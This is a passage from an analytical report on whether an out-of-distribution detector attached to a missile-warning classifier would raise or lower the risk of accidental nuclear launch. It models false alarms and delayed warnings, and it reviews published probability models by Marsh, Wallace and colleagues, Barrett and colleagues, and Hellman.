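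The detector does almost nothing to reduce the risk from false data that look familiar, because it accepts all but the few it would flag needlessly. If the false data enter after the satellite and radar feeds meet, the second sensor will seem to agree as well. Suppose this happens once a century, the classifier always calls the data an attack, and people act in 10% of cases. That would produce a mistaken launch once in 1,000 years, 20 times as often as the unfamiliar events do with the starting values. The detector would reduce the combined risk from familiar-looking data and unfamiliar events by only about 2%.

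### When the flagged event is a real attack

A flag can also delay a correct warning of attack. But it can help if the classifier would otherwise have labelled the attack as harmless. The calculation therefore has to include both effects:

correct warnings lost a year = A × b × f × d

missed attacks recovered a year = A × (1 − b) × f × g

A is the number of unfamiliar attacks a year, b is the chance that the classifier would have labelled one correctly, and f is the chance of a flag. A flag has a chance d of making people report a correctly labelled attack too late or not at all, and a chance g of leading them to recognise an attack they would otherwise have missed.

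Suppose unfamiliar attacks occur on average once in 1,000 years, the classifier would get half of them right, and the detector flags 40% of them. The values of d and g below are invented to show the effect of the time available.

| | d | g | Correct warning lost | Missed attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long flight, with radar data to come | 0.01 | 0.05 | Once in 500,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
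| Short flight, with no radar data in time | 0.3 | 0.1 | Once in 17,000 years | Once in 50,000 years |

With the starting values in the previous section, the detector also prevents one mistaken launch in 50,000 years. It clearly helps on the long flight, but on the short flight it causes six disasters in 100,000 years and prevents four. It is still worth having on the short flight if a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as a missed attack.

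A more sensitive detector would not change whether flagging does more good than harm, as long as it flags strange attacks as often as strange harmless events. Doubling the number of flags would then double the lost warnings, the recovered attacks and the prevented launches. To change the balance, commanders have to reduce d, for example by letting crews report an attack on time without specifying its type.

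### Published models of accidental nuclear war

Researchers have built similar chains since the 1980s, though none of the models here includes an OOD detector. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, come closest to the calculations above because they cover both disasters. They compare launch on impact, on attack assessment, under attack and on warning. For each policy, they calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond, because either its warning and command system had malfunctioned or an attack had destroyed part of its forces. They call their analysis of how many forces would survive "very crude".

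*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) used timelines and NORAD's records to compare two of these policies. Launch on warning allows a response after one kind of sensor reports an attack, while launch under attack requires reports from two kinds. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) focused on false alarms during a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) modelled both calm and crisis periods in the United States and Russia.

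| Model | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh, launch on warning | A false alarm from one kind of sensor that could lead to war | About once a year |
| Marsh, launch under attack | Overlapping false alarms from two kinds of sensor | At most once in 19,467 years |
| Wallace and colleagues, launch on warning | A false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack | About 50% in a lengthy crisis |
| Barrett and colleagues | A US or Russian launch in response to a false alarm | 2% a year on average, with a median of 0.9% |

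The last three models in the table all draw on NORAD's alarm records. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD called 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats, and the annual number rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Only six led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference. Marsh attributed the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new rules on when to call a conference.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice between counting 999 alarms and counting six. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Sennott and Crissey also assumed automatic retaliation if an alarm lasted too long, which amounts to setting h to 1 in the chain above.

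#### Marsh's independence assumption

Marsh arrived at her figure of 19,467 years by assuming one serious false alarm a year, arriving at random, and asking how often a second would follow within 27 minutes. The 27 minutes are the 30-minute flight of a land-based missile less the three minutes needed to launch a response. Dividing the 525,600 minutes in a year by 27 gives about 19,467.

Marsh considered this a cautious estimate, because both alarms might come from the same kind of sensor and would also have to agree on the launch and impact points. But it depends on her stated assumption that the alarms are independent. If one alarm in 100 had a common cause that produced matching reports from both kinds of sensor, such matches would occur once a century, almost 200 times as often as she estimated.

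Her data give a reason to doubt the assumption. The six alarms apparently include those caused by test data in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980. Both errors arose downstream of the sensors, where a single fault can affect both feeds.

#### How long an alarm lasts

Wallace and colleagues' approach depends on whether crews can resolve an alarm before leaders have to decide. Barrett and colleagues adapted this part of it. They assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, so that

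chance that an alarm is still unresolved = exp(−w / y)

where w is the time available for the decision and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. The *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. Under launch on warning, its most likely values of w for the United States are 20.25 minutes for a land-based missile and 3.25 minutes for a submarine missile. The table adds the effect of making the average check a minute shorter or longer.

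| Apparent attack | y = 2.5 minutes | y = 3.5 minutes | y = 4.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | 0.03% unresolved | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Submarine missile | 27% unresolved | 40% | 49% |

At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would produce about 21 alarms. If they all looked like submarine-launched missiles, about eight would remain unresolved when time ran out. If they all looked like land-based missiles, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm would be about 6%.

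An OOD detector could raise or lower y. Its flag might save a minute by leading a crew straight to the odd measurement, which would cut unresolved land-based alarms by a factor of ten, but if the flag added a minute of checking, these alarms would more than triple. Both ratios depend heavily on the exponential distribution, which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge they chose on mathematical grounds without much data.

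#### What drives the 2013 estimate

Barrett and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a disaster. The model multiplies probabilities when several conditions must all occur, and adds rates when any one of several paths is enough. If the total rate is x events a year, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − exp(−xt). The model repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different inputs to reflect uncertainty about them, and 90% of its estimates of the annual probability fall between 0.02% and 7%.

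The probability that leaders launch is one of the most influential inputs, but it is based on almost no data. For calm periods, the model relies on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. It first treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on this case, which gives an average launch probability of one in three. For crises, it has no cases and uses an average of one in two. Leaders may well be far more cautious than these averages imply, in which case the model overstates the risk.

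To check their result, Barrett and colleagues note that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war put a 95% upper bound of 8% on the annual risk. This is the rule of three again, since 3/37 is about 8%. The check can rule out a risk of 10% a year, but it can't distinguish 2% from 0.02%.

They also assume that most inputs are uncorrelated and that false alarms occur at random times, although their account of Cold War procedures shows how a crisis could link several steps. According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them could justify high confidence in an attack. Intelligence of a severe crisis could then replace a second sensor. In the chain above, s would rise from 0.001 towards 1, and h would probably rise at the same time.

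In a crisis, NORAD could also treat an unexplained sensor failure as evidence of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. If similar rules still apply, a fault detector that shut down a suspect sensor during a crisis could make an attack seem more likely. The crew would have to know that software had shut down the sensor, and why.

Halving the number of false alarms reduces the modelled risk by less than half. The model estimates the chance that an alarm reaches national leaders from the number of past alarms that did not. Fewer past alarms provide less evidence that crews can dismiss them safely, so the estimated risk per alarm is higher. Real crews might also lose practice at dismissing false alarms if software removed most of them before the crews saw them.

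Giving leaders more time has a larger effect than adding a detector. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one did, it would fall to 0.5%, a slightly larger reduction than the 40% a detector could achieve at best on one path.

#### Learning from partial failures

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year. He warns that methods developed for nuclear reactors don't transfer easily, because a pump either works or fails, whereas crises vary in severity and depend on people. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, de Neufville and Barrett collected 60 historical incidents but declined to calculate an overall probability.

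Hellman thinks such analysis is still useful for finding weak steps before a disaster. Concorde had no fatal crash until 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. Before then, its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of Concorde's tyre failures had pierced a fuel tank. A warning centre could keep similar records by running exercises on an isolated system. It could insert withheld missile types and false messages, then count how many get past the detector, the classifier, the cross-check between sensors, and the crew.
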